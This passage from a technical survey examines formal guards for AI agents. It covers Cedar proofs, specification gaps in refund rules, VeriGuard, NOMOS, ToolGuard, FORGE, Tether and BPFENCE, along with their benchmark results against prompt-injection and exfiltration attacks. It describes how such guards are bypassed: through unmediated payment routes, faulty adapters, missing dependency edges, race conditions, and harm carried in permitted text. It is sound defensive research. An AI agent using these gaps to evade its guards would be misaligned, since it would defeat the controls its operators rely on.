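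That calculation counts every mistake, but Greenlight can block only those that break a rule. After Greenlight blocks a bad step, the agent still has to find a good one to finish the task. In an announcement quoted in TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'*, the company nevertheless says that the accuracy Greenlight provides means agents "can be trusted with even high-stakes tasks".

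Shawn Bice of AWS was more careful in an interview with the Czech magazine Computertrends, *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*. He said that Greenlight searches combinations of possible tool calls and returns a counterexample if one breaks a rule. If it finds none, the proof holds only for the rules and system that the organisation has specified and modelled. People still have to decide how to resolve the conflicts that Greenlight finds. Automated reasoning can support only Bice's version. The press reports contain AWS's descriptions of a preview and customers' plans for it, but no measurements of how well it works.

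### Rules that consider one request at a time

Cedar evaluates each request using its contents and the data supplied with it, and keeps no record of earlier requests. A solver can therefore prove that no single refund reaches $500. An agent could still issue 100 refunds of $499, totaling $49,900. The proof is correct, but it doesn't limit the total, which the owner probably cared about.

An application can keep the total and pass it to Cedar with each request, as with `context.spent` in the spending rule. The proof then depends on another program updating the total correctly. AInauten's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* reports that AWS has since added rules about sequences of actions to AgentCore, written in an open-source language called Dogwood. The same update added rate limits, which HKU SPACE's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes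 as ceilings on how fast agents use tokens and calls. A rate limit alone would not stop an agent from making the 100 refunds slowly.

Some of the supplied data may also come from a learned component. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* shows that AgentCore's rules can now test confidence scores from Bedrock Guardrails, AWS's content filter. A solver can prove that the rules block every request whose score for harmful content is above some threshold. It can't prove that a harmful request will get a high score, because the formula represents the score only as a number.

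### A consistent rule with the wrong limit

A rule can pass the automatic checks and still be wrong. For example, AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* lists two requirements for a refund tool: only a user called John may process refunds, and refunds are limited to "$500 or less". But the Cedar policy it gives tests whether the amount is less than 500, so John can't refund exactly $500.

This policy permits some requests and blocks others, its conditions can all hold together, and there is no second rule to conflict with it. A containment query would also find nothing wrong, because every refund the policy permits is within the stated limit. To find the mistake, someone has to write the requirement separately as amount ≤ 500 and ask the solver whether the two versions ever give different results. In whole dollars, the solver would return 500, the only amount for which they do.

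That comparison can't find a mistake that both versions share. A refund of −$100 is below $500, so both would permit it. Unless the tool itself rejects negative amounts, John's refund might charge the customer $100.

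## Do the formal rules say what their authors meant?

The refund policy with the wrong limit was a mistranslation of a clear requirement. Often the requirement itself is unclear. Suppose a company's policy contains the sentence "a customer may be refunded at most 100". If aₖ is the amount of a customer's k-th refund, an engineer could formalize the sentence in at least three ways:

- Per refund: aₖ ≤ 100 for every k.
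- Per day: the refunds on any one day add up to at most 100.
- Per customer: all the customer's refunds together add up to at most 100.

The table shows how a guard for each reading handles four requests from one customer. Each guard counts only the refunds it has allowed towards its total.

| Request | Per refund | Per day | Per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday morning, 60 | Allow | Allow | Allow |
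| Monday afternoon, 50 | Allow | Block | Block |
| Tuesday, 70 | Allow | Allow | Block |
| Wednesday, 110 | Block | Block | Block |
| Total refunded | 180 | 130 | 60 |

An engineer could prove in Lean that each guard enforces its own formula, and all three proofs would be valid. The proof checker receives only the formula, so it can't detect that the company meant something else. This difference between a written rule and its formal version is called the specification gap.

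Even the strictest reading may not match what the company meant. A guard that limits the customer's total also satisfies the other two formulas, but if the company meant a daily limit, the guard wrongly refuses the 70 on Tuesday. The loosest reading can allow too much, like the rule that let an agent issue 100 refunds of $499. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes business workflows in which every step passes its own check but the workflow as a whole breaks the policy, and lists "Cumulative Sum Violation" as one of four forms of this failure.

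Translating a long policy by hand is slow, so several research groups have language models do it. Their systems differ in what the model writes and what must happen before the guard accepts it.

### VeriGuard: a proof against drafted constraints

In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a language model drafts both the guard's code and the constraints the code must satisfy. Given a request in English and a description of the agent, the model writes a Python function that allows or denies an action, and lists the arguments the function needs. It separately writes the constraints as if-then statements.

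The model then checks for ambiguities and generates questions for the user. If no user is available, it selects the most plausible answers itself. This step determines which of the three readings of the refund rule is used.

Next, the model writes tests and revises the function until it passes them or reaches a limit on attempts. Finally, it turns the constraints into contracts for Nagini, a static verifier for Python. Nagini tries to prove a statement called a Hoare triple,

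{precondition} function {postcondition}.

A formal rule with a precondition and a postcondition means that if the precondition holds when the function starts, the function halts and the postcondition holds when it ends. If the rule limits each refund separately, the precondition might be that the amount is not negative, and the postcondition that the function allows the refund only if the amount is at most 100.

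If the proof fails, the model can use Nagini's error report to revise either the function or the constraints. A proof may therefore succeed because the model weakened a constraint, so the user has to read the final constraints, not just the first draft.

VeriGuard also uses a language model at run time to extract the function's arguments, because the function needs structured input and the agent's data may be free text. If the model extracts a refund of 1,000 as 100, the proved function still applies the correct rule, but to 100 instead of 1,000.

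Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench, which covers ten agents and four types of attack, including malicious instructions and false memories. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the underlying model, 51.9% of attacks succeeded on average without a defence, and none succeeded with VeriGuard. A simpler baseline, in which a language model checked whether each action broke the policy, also stopped every attack. But agents completed only 40.2% of their tasks with that baseline, compared with 63.3% with VeriGuard. The pattern was the same with three other underlying models.

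Formal verification contributed little to these figures. When the researchers added VeriGuard's parts one at a time, the first generated function cut the attack success rate from 53.5% to about 10%, and the rate reached zero before they added formal verification. Average task success was 44.6% when VeriGuard only halted the forbidden tool call, and 63.3% when it also reported the broken rule to the agent and let it plan again.

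Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the soundness of VeriGuard's verification depends on users checking by hand that the constraints express their intent. The benchmarks don't measure how often the drafted constraints match that intent. On EICU-AC, which tests access to hospital databases, VeriGuard classified every request correctly, while an earlier system called GuardAgent scored 98.7%. On Mind2Web-SC, which tests rules for web tasks, VeriGuard scored 95.1% with GPT-4o, behind the 98.4% of AGrail, a system that checks actions with a language model.

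### NOMOS: rules from a fixed vocabulary

A language model can do less damage if it writes no code. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) lets the model choose only from a list of conditions, such as "the user has confirmed" or "the ticket is basic economy". People write the code that evaluates each condition. The list has 34 conditions for the three companies in τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark also used for LEANGUARD.

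A rule names a condition, the tools it applies to and the policy sentence it came from. Some rules block a call while the condition holds, and others block it until the condition holds. NOMOS produces the rules in four steps:

1. Parse splits the written policy into clauses.
2. Extract has a language model propose rules for each clause, and repeats this five times.
3. Resolve uses ordinary code to repair or reject faulty proposals, then keeps those that win a majority vote over the five runs.
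4. Materialize writes out the remaining rules, with a report on every repair and rejection.

The faults that Resolve looks for can make a gate useless. For example, the shop's policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the beginning of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two look-up tools that perform it, so the agent could never have used any tool. Resolve exempted the two look-up tools from the rule.

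Resolve also catches rules that read an argument their tool doesn't have, rules that require confirmation before the agent looks something up, and conditions that no available tool could satisfy. It found such faults in 29 of 79 proposals for the airline and 7 of 53 for the shop. After merging duplicates, NOMOS enforced 10 rules for the airline and 5 for the shop. In a separate experiment without any of the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not work.

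These checks need only the rule, the list of tools and two small tables about the conditions, so they run in milliseconds without a solver or proof assistant. They show that a rule can function, but not that it matches the meaning of the clause. Because they examine rules one at a time, they can also miss a deadlock in which two rules each block the tool that would satisfy the other.

The fixed vocabulary limits what the gate can enforce. To enforce a daily refund limit, someone would first have to write a condition that adds up the day's refunds. If no condition fits a clause, the gate silently fails to enforce it. NOMOS's model proposed rules from only six of the eight sections of the airline's policy and eight of the twelve sections of the shop's. The gate also can't control what an agent says to a customer.

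Yu and colleagues measured violations with separate sets of hand-written rules. The share of the airline agent's state-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% without the gate to 2.6% with it. For the shop agent, the share fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. Average task success rose from 39.2% to 47.6% for the airline and fell from 52.4% to 50.2% for the shop, but neither change is statistically significant. The airline's gain is significant when success means completing the same task two, three or four times in a row.

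The airline's 66.3% violation rate without the gate depends on how one reads the policy. The policy requires an agent to list the details of an action and obtain an explicit "yes" before it changes a booking. Yu and colleagues' rules require a new "yes" for each change. If one "yes" may cover several changes announced together, 36.8% of the calls were violations. With the gate, the rate is 2.6% on either reading.

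The researchers also tested NOMOS on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, and wrote their own policies because AgentDojo has none. In banking, the attack success rate fell from 46.5% to zero, while the success rate on legitimate tasks without an attack fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. But in 8 of the 288 attacked runs, the agent sent money the attacker had asked for to a payee already in the account's history. The gate allowed this because its condition for a requested payment checks only whether the payee is known, not whether the user asked for that payment.

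The gate interfered with legitimate tasks much more in Slack, a workplace messaging service. It stopped all the attacks there, which had succeeded 70.5% of the time without it, but success on legitimate tasks fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. Many of those tasks require the agent to use a link or channel it found by reading messages, and the rules allow only targets the user has named. NOMOS is proprietary, so outsiders can inspect the published rules but can't rerun the compiler or the gate.

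### ToolGuard: code that passes its tests

Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, accept guard code because it passes tests. Their system, ToolGuard, has a language model match passages of a company's policy to tools and write examples of requests that obey or break each rule. The model turns these examples into tests, then writes a Python guard for each tool and revises it until the tests pass or the attempts run out. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* documents a component that offers this method to agent developers.

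The researchers also wrote 61 tests by hand to check the finished guards. The best model's guards passed an average of 82% when people matched the policy to the tools, and 75% when a model did. For one tool, the guard passed only 54%. The best matcher found an average of 77% of the relevant passages, so the matching step loses some rules before any code is written.

ToolGuard's main evaluation used 22 airline tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. In each task, the customer asks for something the policy forbids. Task success rose from 45.0% without guards to 68.5% with them, and the share of tasks in which all ten attempts succeeded rose from 22.7% to 50.0%. Having the agent reread the policy before each action raised that share only to 27.3%. Because every task contained a forbidden request, these results provide little evidence of how often the guards would block legitimate ones.

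Tests and proofs can miss the same error, as the refund rule shows. A natural set of tests would check that refunds of 60 and 100 are allowed and one of 101 is blocked. All three readings of the rule pass, because no test includes an earlier refund. Testing every possible amount for a single refund would not tell the readings apart, and neither would a proof that covers every such amount. A test needs at least two refunds to do that.

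The published numbers aren't enough to rank the three systems, because the researchers used different benchmarks, tasks and models. The table compares what each system accepts as evidence.

| | VeriGuard | NOMOS | ToolGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model writes | Python function, constraints and tests | Rules that use a fixed list of conditions | Python guards and tests |
| What a guard or rule must pass | The tests and Nagini's proof | Structural checks and a majority vote | The tests |
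| Language model at run time | Yes, to fill in the arguments | No | No |
| Misreading that can get through | One shared by the function, constraints and tests | One that wins the vote | One shared by the guards and tests |

### When one model writes the rule and the code

Suppose a company's rule allows refunds of "at most 100", and a model interprets this as a limit on each refund. It writes a function that compares each amount with 100, a constraint with the same comparison, and tests that use single refunds. The function passes the tests, and Nagini proves that it satisfies the constraint, but the company may have meant a daily limit.

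A proof or test compares two translations of the same rule, so it exposes a misreading only if the translations differ. Suppose, for example, that each translation has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, both translations are wrong in 1% of cases, and some of those errors will still be caught because the translations disagree. If both translations always share the same misreading, the error goes undetected in all 10% of cases.

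None of the three papers measures how often a model makes the same mistake in both places. The nearest evidence is that ToolGuard's guards failed 18% to 25% of the hand-written tests after the model had revised them against its own tests. That figure isn't a rate of shared misreadings, because Zwerdling and colleagues attribute many of the failures to faulty code that stopped guards from finishing, and some guards may never have passed the model's own tests.

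A different author can make the same mistake. The airline's policy contains the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", and from this NOMOS's model derived a rule that blocks every use of the tool for changing flights. But the same tool also changes the cabin, and another clause lets basic-economy passengers move to a better cabin on the same flights. The people who wrote the reference rules made this mistake too, so their rules refused all 228 of the recorded calls that NOMOS's rules refused, including some that the policy permits. Because the two sets of rules agreed on these calls, Yu and colleagues found the error only when they compared individual refusals with the full policy.

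### Checking the translation

The obvious remedy is for people to review the rules, as with LEANGUARD and AWS Greenlight. Sankar and colleagues report that two of LEANGUARD's reviewed rules are still stricter than the written policy. Reviewers can also easily overlook a missing rule. ToolGuard has an optional review screen that highlights the policy sentences no rule covers. None of these papers measures how many errors reviewers catch.

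A company can also commission two translations and look for requests on which they disagree. For rules in a language like Cedar, a solver can do this with the same query that compares an old version of a policy with a new one. Two runs of NOMOS's compiler on the same travel policy gave different rules for calendar events. One rule checked whether the user had named the event, while the other checked only whether the user had asked for some change, and it let an attacker's event through in one of 140 runs. A comparison would have exposed the difference before the gate went into use. A majority vote settles such differences without showing them to anyone, and five runs of one model are hardly independent.

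Yu and colleagues had a second language model judge 160 calls against the clauses that their hand-written rules cover. The rules had already classified these calls, and the model disagreed with them on 77. In 43 cases, the disagreement was about how to read the requirement for confirmation, and in 30 the model had the facts wrong. But three cases revealed real omissions from the rules, such as a failure to check where a refund goes. Repairing the rules raised the measured violation rate for the shop with the gate from 3.3% to 6.9%.

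Policy owners who can't read formulas can still judge examples. ToolGuard writes examples for this purpose, such as a customer who tries to cancel an uninsured economy ticket 36 hours after booking. Zwerdling and colleagues report that such examples help people evaluate the rules, but give no figures. The most useful examples are those on which the candidate readings disagree. For the refund rule, two questions are enough:

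- A customer received 60 this morning. May she receive another 50 this afternoon?
- If not, may she receive 70 tomorrow?

A "yes" to the first question means the limit is per refund. If the first answer is "no", a "yes" to the second means the limit is per day, and a "no" means it is per customer. The questions identify the right reading only if it is among the candidates. A company that meant 100 per order would answer "it depends", which would at least show that a reading is missing.

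Replaying recorded actions can reveal misreadings nobody anticipated. NOMOS runs its rules over transcripts of an agent that worked without the gate, and counts how many calls each rule would have blocked in tasks the agent completed successfully. The telephone company's policy included the instruction to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". During development, the model turned this into a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is when they are appropriate. The rule passed every structural check, but in the replay it blocked 47 of 49 payment requests.

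NOMOS flags a rule for a particular tool when it blocks at least 90% of such calls. That threshold caught the reversed rule but missed the misreading about basic economy. For the tool that changes flights, the airline's rules together blocked 31 of 43 calls, or 72.1%, mostly because of the stricter reading of the confirmation rule. Replaying successful tasks also detects only rules that block too much. If the company meant a daily limit, a guard that limited each refund separately would still allow all the legitimate refunds and pass the replay. To detect that error, the company would need recordings of requests that its staff had rightly refused, such as the second refund on Monday.

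## What must the guard observe for its proof to apply?

Suppose the company has settled what its spending limit means, and an engineer has proved that the guard enforces it. The proof covers the payments that reach the guard and the numbers that arrive with them. It applies to the company's actual spending only if every payment must pass through the guard (complete mediation) and the adapter gives the guard correct facts.

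Mediation fails if the agent has another way to pay. Suppose the guard checks every call to the payment tool, but the agent also has a web browser and can read a document that contains the company's card number. With 60 already spent, the agent buys something for 50 on a supplier's website, bringing real spending to 110. The guard's total is still 60, so it allows another 40 through the payment tool, and real spending reaches 150. Every theorem about the variable `spent` is still true, but the variable no longer matches the company's real spending.

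The adapter can cause the same damage even when every payment goes through the guard. Suppose the adapter reads the total from the bank's list of settled payments, and 30 of the 60 is still pending. The adapter reports 30, the guard allows a payment of 70, and the total reaches 130.

An adapter can be inexact if it errs only on the safe side. Let s be the real total, ŝ the total that the adapter reports, a the proposed amount and L the limit. The guard ensures that ŝ + a ≤ L, which guarantees the company's requirement, s + a ≤ L, whenever ŝ ≥ s. A reported total that is too low can let through payments that exceed the limit, so the safe error is to report one that is too high, although this blocks some valid payments. For a car approaching an obstacle, the safe error is to report a distance that is too short. Engineers can often justify the claim that an adapter errs only on the safe side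 even when they can't justify the claim that it is accurate.

### The guarantee as a contract

An assume-guarantee contract states what a component must do and what its surroundings must provide for that requirement to apply. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) writes it as a triple (V, A, G), where A is the assumption, G is the guarantee and V is the set of basic statements that both use. In one example, the assumption is that a policy service provides valid authorization information, and the guarantee is that an agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit. If the limit is 100 but the service reports 1,000, an agent that refunds 900 still satisfies the contract because the assumption is false.

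In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) guarantee that FORGE, their guard for language-model agents, lets no action run if the policy derives a denial for it. The guarantee assumes that FORGE intercepts every relevant action before it has an outside effect, and that the facts FORGE receives faithfully describe the events, identities and dependencies that the policy mentions.

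The dependencies are the hardest facts to supply. FORGE keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with an edge from each event to any later event that may depend on it. One of its rules is

deny(a) if external(a) ∧ tainted(a) ∧ secret(a).

An action is tainted if a chain of edges leads to it from untrusted input, and secret if a chain leads to it from sensitive data. Suppose an agent reads a supplier's document that contains hidden instructions, reads a confidential file, and then tries to email someone outside the company. Edges lead from both files to the email, so FORGE blocks it.

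Suppose the engineers forgot to record what the tool for reading confidential files returns. FORGE's rule language treats any fact it can't derive as false, so the email counts as free of secrets and even a correct evaluator allows it. LEANGUARD denies a call when data are missing, but that would not help here, because a missing edge looks the same as no dependency.

When a dependency is uncertain, FORGE adds an edge. For example, it treats each message from the language model as dependent on every message in the history the model received. Palumbo and colleagues call extra edges conservative because they may lead to more blocking. This is true for the rule about secrets, but not for every rule they want to support. If a rule permits a call only when its history contains a manager's approval, an adapter that adds an extra edge could connect the call to an approval of something else, and the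 guard could then allow a call it should block.

In five trials of an attack like the one above, an agent prompted not to leak data sent top-secret plans to the attacker every time, but it never did with FORGE. On AgentDojo, FORGE's policy reduced the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, while success on legitimate tasks fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. These tests cover only the routes the benchmark gives an agent, so they can't show that a real deployment has no others.

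The guard also cannot check complete mediation for itself, because a payment that bypasses it leaves no record in its log. The company can find such payments by comparing the log with an independent record, such as its bank statement. A nightly comparison will reveal the 50 spent on the supplier's website, but only after the money has gone.

### Running a command before judging it

A call to a payment tool names the amount and the payee. A shell command may reveal much less, because a line that runs a script can read, change or send anything the script's author chose. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, describe a guard for such commands, developed mainly at Google DeepMind and Google. Tether finds out what a command does by running it in isolation:

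1. It runs the command on a disposable layer over the file system, which keeps the command's changes apart from the real files.
2. It records the command's system calls, and a proxy holds each outgoing network request.
3. It translates these records into abstract actions of 11 kinds, such as "read", "copy" and "upload".
4. A policy written in Lean allows or denies each abstract action.
5. If the policy allows them all, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards them.

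Ligatti and colleagues' monitors could hold back only actions whose effects they could imitate. A disposable layer imitates file changes well, but it can't imitate a web server's reply. The proxy therefore checks each request against what the command has done so far, then forwards or drops it. If the command later does something forbidden, Tether can still discard the file changes but can't recall requests already forwarded.

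### The same upload, allowed and then denied

Sistla and colleagues give the example of a company that keeps an inventory of its servers in a sensitive file. An agent may read the inventory and may upload a status report to an outside website, but the inventory must not reach that site. The agent proposes to upload the report, overwrite the report file with the inventory, and upload that file again.

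The two upload commands are identical, so a guard that checks only the current command must allow both or deny both. Tether instead labels each file. The inventory starts as Sensitive and the report as Public, and the rule allows an upload only if the file is labeled Public.

| Command | Abstract action | Report's label before | Decision | Report's label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | upload(report, website) | Public | Allow | Public |
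| Copy the inventory over the report | copy(inventory, report) | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
| Upload the report again | upload(report, website) | Sensitive | Deny | Sensitive |

Labels that follow data in this way are the basis of information-flow control. Write σ(f) for the label of file f, and x ⊔ y for the least strict label that is at least as strict as both x and y. Leaving aside a label that Tether attaches to the destination's folder, copying file f to file g sets

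σ(g) = σ(f),

and combining files f₁ and f₂ into g sets

σ(g) = σ(f₁) ⊔ σ(f₂).

If the agent first copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file over the report, the label moves twice and the same rule blocks the upload. A guard that keeps only a log of past events must match the whole chain of copies. Sistla and colleagues show that in Dogwood, the language AWS uses for rules about sequences, each number of copies needs its own pattern. With m kinds of copying action, a guard needs m + m² + … + mᵏ patterns to cover chains of up to k copies. Three kinds of action and chains of up to four copies require 120 patterns. A broader rule could block the upload of any file written after the agent read the inventory, but it would also block a report copied from a public template.

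The simple upload rule would not stop an agent from displaying the inventory and then typing its contents into a web request. Tether therefore also labels the agent's context, the text the language model is working from. When a command displays a file, the context label becomes at least as strict as the file's label. A fuller version of the sample policy allows an upload to an outside site only if both the file and the context are Public.

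This closes the gap but makes the policy much more restrictive. None of Tether's actions can lower the context label, so once an agent has displayed the inventory for a local check, the fuller policy blocks every later upload to the outside site, including the harmless report that the company wanted to allow. Sistla and colleagues left out an action for lowering labels because their benchmark policy didn't need one. They say it would be easy to add, but someone would then have to decide when lowering a label is safe.

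### What Lean proves about Tether

Tether's adapter translates system calls into abstract actions. Sistla and colleagues call it a "semantic contract" because their guarantees hold only if the translation is correct. The table shows which claims are proved and which rest on tests or assumptions.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Adding a permissive rule can't override a denial | Lean proof |
| No other rule can bypass a policy that the author marks as required | Lean proof |
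| The order of the rules doesn't affect the decision | Lean proof |
| A denied action leaves all labels unchanged | Lean proof |
| The policy used in the experiments satisfies seven invariants, for example that Secret data never enter the context of an agent that starts without any | Lean proof |
| The translation turns system calls into the right abstract actions | Fuzz tests and simulated attacks |
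| The kernel, the disposable layer, the call recorder and the proxy work correctly | Assumption |

The invariants hold for abstract action sequences of any length. They would be hard to confirm by reading the policy, because it has 24 rules and many exceptions.

Fuzz testing runs a program on many generated inputs. Here, the fuzzer generates chains of file operations and derives the correct abstract actions from each chain. It then carries out the same chain with randomly chosen commands, and Tether infers the actions from the system calls. The test checks whether the two sets of actions lead to the same policy decisions and final labels. Like Amazon's tests of Cedar, it can find disagreements but can't show that none remain.

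The translation also has to work with incomplete information. System calls show that a script read one file and then wrote another, but not whether the second file contains anything from the first. Tether assumes that it does and records that a copy took place. This can cause false alarms, but for rules about secrets those are safer than missed leaks.

Sistla and colleagues also had a language model try to defeat Tether in ten tasks. Its attacks on an early version succeeded 40% of the time. The researchers repaired the gaps they found in the translation, and two versions later the success rate was zero. Proofs about abstract actions could not have revealed those gaps, because an action that the translation misses never reaches the policy. Another language model discarded attacks outside the range of actions that Tether covers, so the zero success rate applies only within that range.

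### How well Tether detects attacks

The main evaluation replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. Some runs contain only a legitimate task, and others add a harmful one. The evaluation compared Tether with Auto Mode, a language-model monitor in Anthropic's Claude Code, first with Auto Mode's default rules and then with Tether's policy added.

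| Benchmark and monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Legitimate runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest, Tether | 199 of 199 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| MonitoringBenchHonest, Auto Mode | 173 of 199 (86.9%) | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| MonitoringBenchHonest, Auto Mode with the policy | 164 of 199 (82.4%) | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena, Tether | 145 of 145 (100%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| LinuxArena, Auto Mode | 142 of 145 (97.9%) | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
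| LinuxArena, Auto Mode with the policy | 143 of 145 (98.6%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

Tether blocked every attack, but the researchers kept only the runs it can handle, in which every action ran in the foreground, could be recorded and had a meaning that Tether models. They also used a language model to refine the policy against benchmark recordings, and they describe no tasks held back for the final test. Tether may therefore do worse on new tasks.

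Of the 74 false alarms, 50 came from unrequested edits to protected files and 7 from requests to websites not declared in the task. Sistla and colleagues consider those denials correct. The other 17 came from commands that open sensitive files without necessarily using their contents, such as a search of the whole disk.

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 is an attack, then at its overall false-alarm rate of 4.7%, Tether would block that attack and about 47 legitimate runs.

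The paper doesn't count the runs left out of scope, but it reports that 28.2% of runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena contain behaviour that can be judged only by reading content. A further 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, use background processes or databases, whose effects Tether can't yet follow in detail, though the paper is unclear about which totals these percentages refer to. Tether can stop those runs and keep its guarantee by forbidding background processes and databases altogether, but the paper doesn't report how much legitimate work this would prevent.

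### Events the kernel can block

To block an action, a guard must observe it before it completes. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) addresses this problem with BPFENCE, which compiles policies into eBPF programs. Each program is attached to a point in the kernel, called a hook, and runs when the kernel reaches that point. Linux Security Module (LSM) hooks run the program before a sensitive operation completes, so the program can refuse the operation by returning an error. Tracepoints run it after an event has happened. Kprobes can be attached to almost any kernel function, but only to gather information. BPFENCE treats an event as controllable if it has an LSM hook, and as observable if it has only a tracepoint or kprobe.

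Galletta's main example is an intruder who moves from one machine to another. A process reads a private key for remote login, connects to another machine's login port, and then starts a new program. Each step is common in normal work, so the policy forbids only the complete sequence. In the notation of LEANGUARD's rules about history, the condition that must never hold is

start program ∧ ONCE(connect ∧ ONCE(read key)).

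BPFENCE records for each process whether it has read a key and whether it has connected since. If the process then tries to start a program, BPFENCE blocks the attempt and kills the process.

The compiler must ensure that the kernel can carry out this response, so BPFENCE's type system gives each policy a type based on how a violation can arise.

| Type | How a violation can arise | Permitted responses |
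|---|---|---|
| C | A controllable event | Alert, deny or kill |
| O | An event that the kernel can only observe | Alert |
| T | A missed deadline | Alert |

The types are ordered C, O, T, from most to least enforceable, and a policy takes the least enforceable type among its parts. If all three events in the example have security hooks, the policy has type C and may kill the process. On a machine where only a tracepoint reports new programs, the same policy has type O, and the compiler rejects it. Without this check, an operator could install a policy meant to block an action that the machine reports only after it has happened.

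Suppose the operator adds a rule that a process must close every file within five seconds of opening it. No single event breaks this rule, so the kernel has no event to refuse. The rule has type T, and so does any policy that contains it. The compiler would reject the "kill" response for the whole policy, including the rule about intruders, so the operator should put the two rules in separate policies.

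Like other sound checkers, the type system can reject policies that would work. If the kernel could observe the reading of the key but not prevent it, the policy would have type O, even though the kernel could still refuse to start the new program.

BPFENCE derives a monitor from a policy, and Galletta proves that this monitor raises no false alarms and misses no violations. The proof that it misses no violations assumes that every relevant event reaches the monitor, and that some event arrives after each deadline so that the monitor can detect that the deadline has passed. The compiler that turns the monitor into eBPF code is part of the trusted computing base.

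A monitor can receive every relevant event and still miss a violation. If one process reads the key and a process it started makes the connection, a monitor that keeps a separate history for each process won't detect the full sequence. BPFENCE therefore passes a process's history on to the processes it starts. One file can also have several names, so for rules that name a specific file, BPFENCE tracks the file's identity instead of its name. Galletta presents these measures as a first step, and the threat model still assumes that attackers don't actively try to evade the policy, which is a weak assumption for an agent under an attacker's influence.

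### When the kernel lacks the necessary detail

A security hook that can block an event may not receive the facts the policy needs. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tests a client's website for security flaws. The agent may contact only subdomains of example.com, make at most 10,000 requests, and use only HTTP's GET and HEAD methods, which request information and are not meant to change anything.

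The kernel has access to the address the agent contacts, but encryption hides the HTTP method. To enforce the rule about methods, the guard has to intercept requests before encryption, for example in the agent's web tool. Even the rule about subdomains needs an adapter to translate names, because connections go to numerical addresses. A name under example.com may lead to another company's server, so the adapter must apply a fixed rule for such cases. It must also repeat the translation at intervals, because the address behind a name can change.

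David and colleagues prove in Lean that, for any finite sequence of proposed actions, the actions their monitor lets through satisfy the contract. The theorem assumes nothing about the language model, so it holds even if an attacker controls the model. It applies to a real system only if every relevant effect produces a correct event and that event reaches the monitor before the effect occurs. David and colleagues call these requirements "deployment obligations, not mechanized lemmas".

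The client also wants the agent's findings to go only to its own dashboard. The guard enforces this rule using a declaration of what kind of data each request carries. It does not read the request itself, so the theorem doesn't cover a finding hidden inside a permitted request.

### Harm in permitted actions

Some harm would escape the rules even if every event arrived complete and on time. The attacks that still succeeded against LEANGUARD caused harm through what the agent wrote, such as a wrong diagnosis. A coding agent can likewise deliberately add a flaw to a file it is supposed to edit. A guard can record that the agent edited the file or sent the reply, but the harm depends on what the text means. *From Alignment to Access Control* likewise argues that some company policies have no deterministic means of enforcement and need a model's judgement, while others need firm guarantees that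 a model can't give.

A designer can remove some of these cases by giving the agent less to write. For example, to prevent an agent from misstating a customer's bill, code can insert the amount from the billing database into a fixed sentence. The agent then chooses only whether to send it, and a guard can check which account the sentence refers to. This works for amounts and dates but not for medical advice, where the useful part is the free text.

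A learned monitor can at least read such text. David and colleagues run one alongside their verified guard to look for suspicious content, explain denials and refer doubtful cases to a person. They call the monitor mitigation and claim no guarantee for it, because a carefully written input may deceive it.

A learned monitor can work alongside the guard without weakening the proof, provided that the monitor can only add denials. If the system carries out an action only when both approve it, the guard has still approved every action carried out. If the monitor could overturn a denial, the proof would no longer cover the actions it let through. The monitor should decide before the spending guard does, because the guard adds each payment it allows to its total, which would otherwise include payments that the monitor then blocked.

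A second monitor also adds false alarms. In the Tether experiments, Auto Mode with its default rules blocked 9.7% of legitimate runs across the two benchmarks, and Tether blocked 4.7%. Requiring approval from both would have blocked between 9.7% and 14.4%, depending on how much their false alarms overlapped. It would have caught no additional attacks, because Tether alone blocked every attack in the test. Any benefit would have to come from catching attacks contained in the content, but Sistla and colleagues excluded those from the comparison, and David and colleagues report no measurements of their learned layer.

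## How does shared mutable state weaken the proof?

Even when every payment passes through the spending guard and the adapter reports correct facts, two simultaneous payments can break the limit. Suppose the company has spent 60 of its limit of 100, the agent sends two requests for 30, and two processors run the guard at once. Both can read the total as 60 and approve their requests, which brings spending to 120.

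| Step | Call A | Call B | Stored total | Actually spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 60 | | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | | Reads 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | Finds that 30 ≤ 40 | | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | | Finds that 30 ≤ 40 | 60 | 60 |
| 5 | Writes 90 and allows | | 90 | 90 |
| 6 | | Writes 90 and allows | 90 | 120 |

The company has now spent 120. Because the stored total is only 90, the guard will allow another payment of 10.

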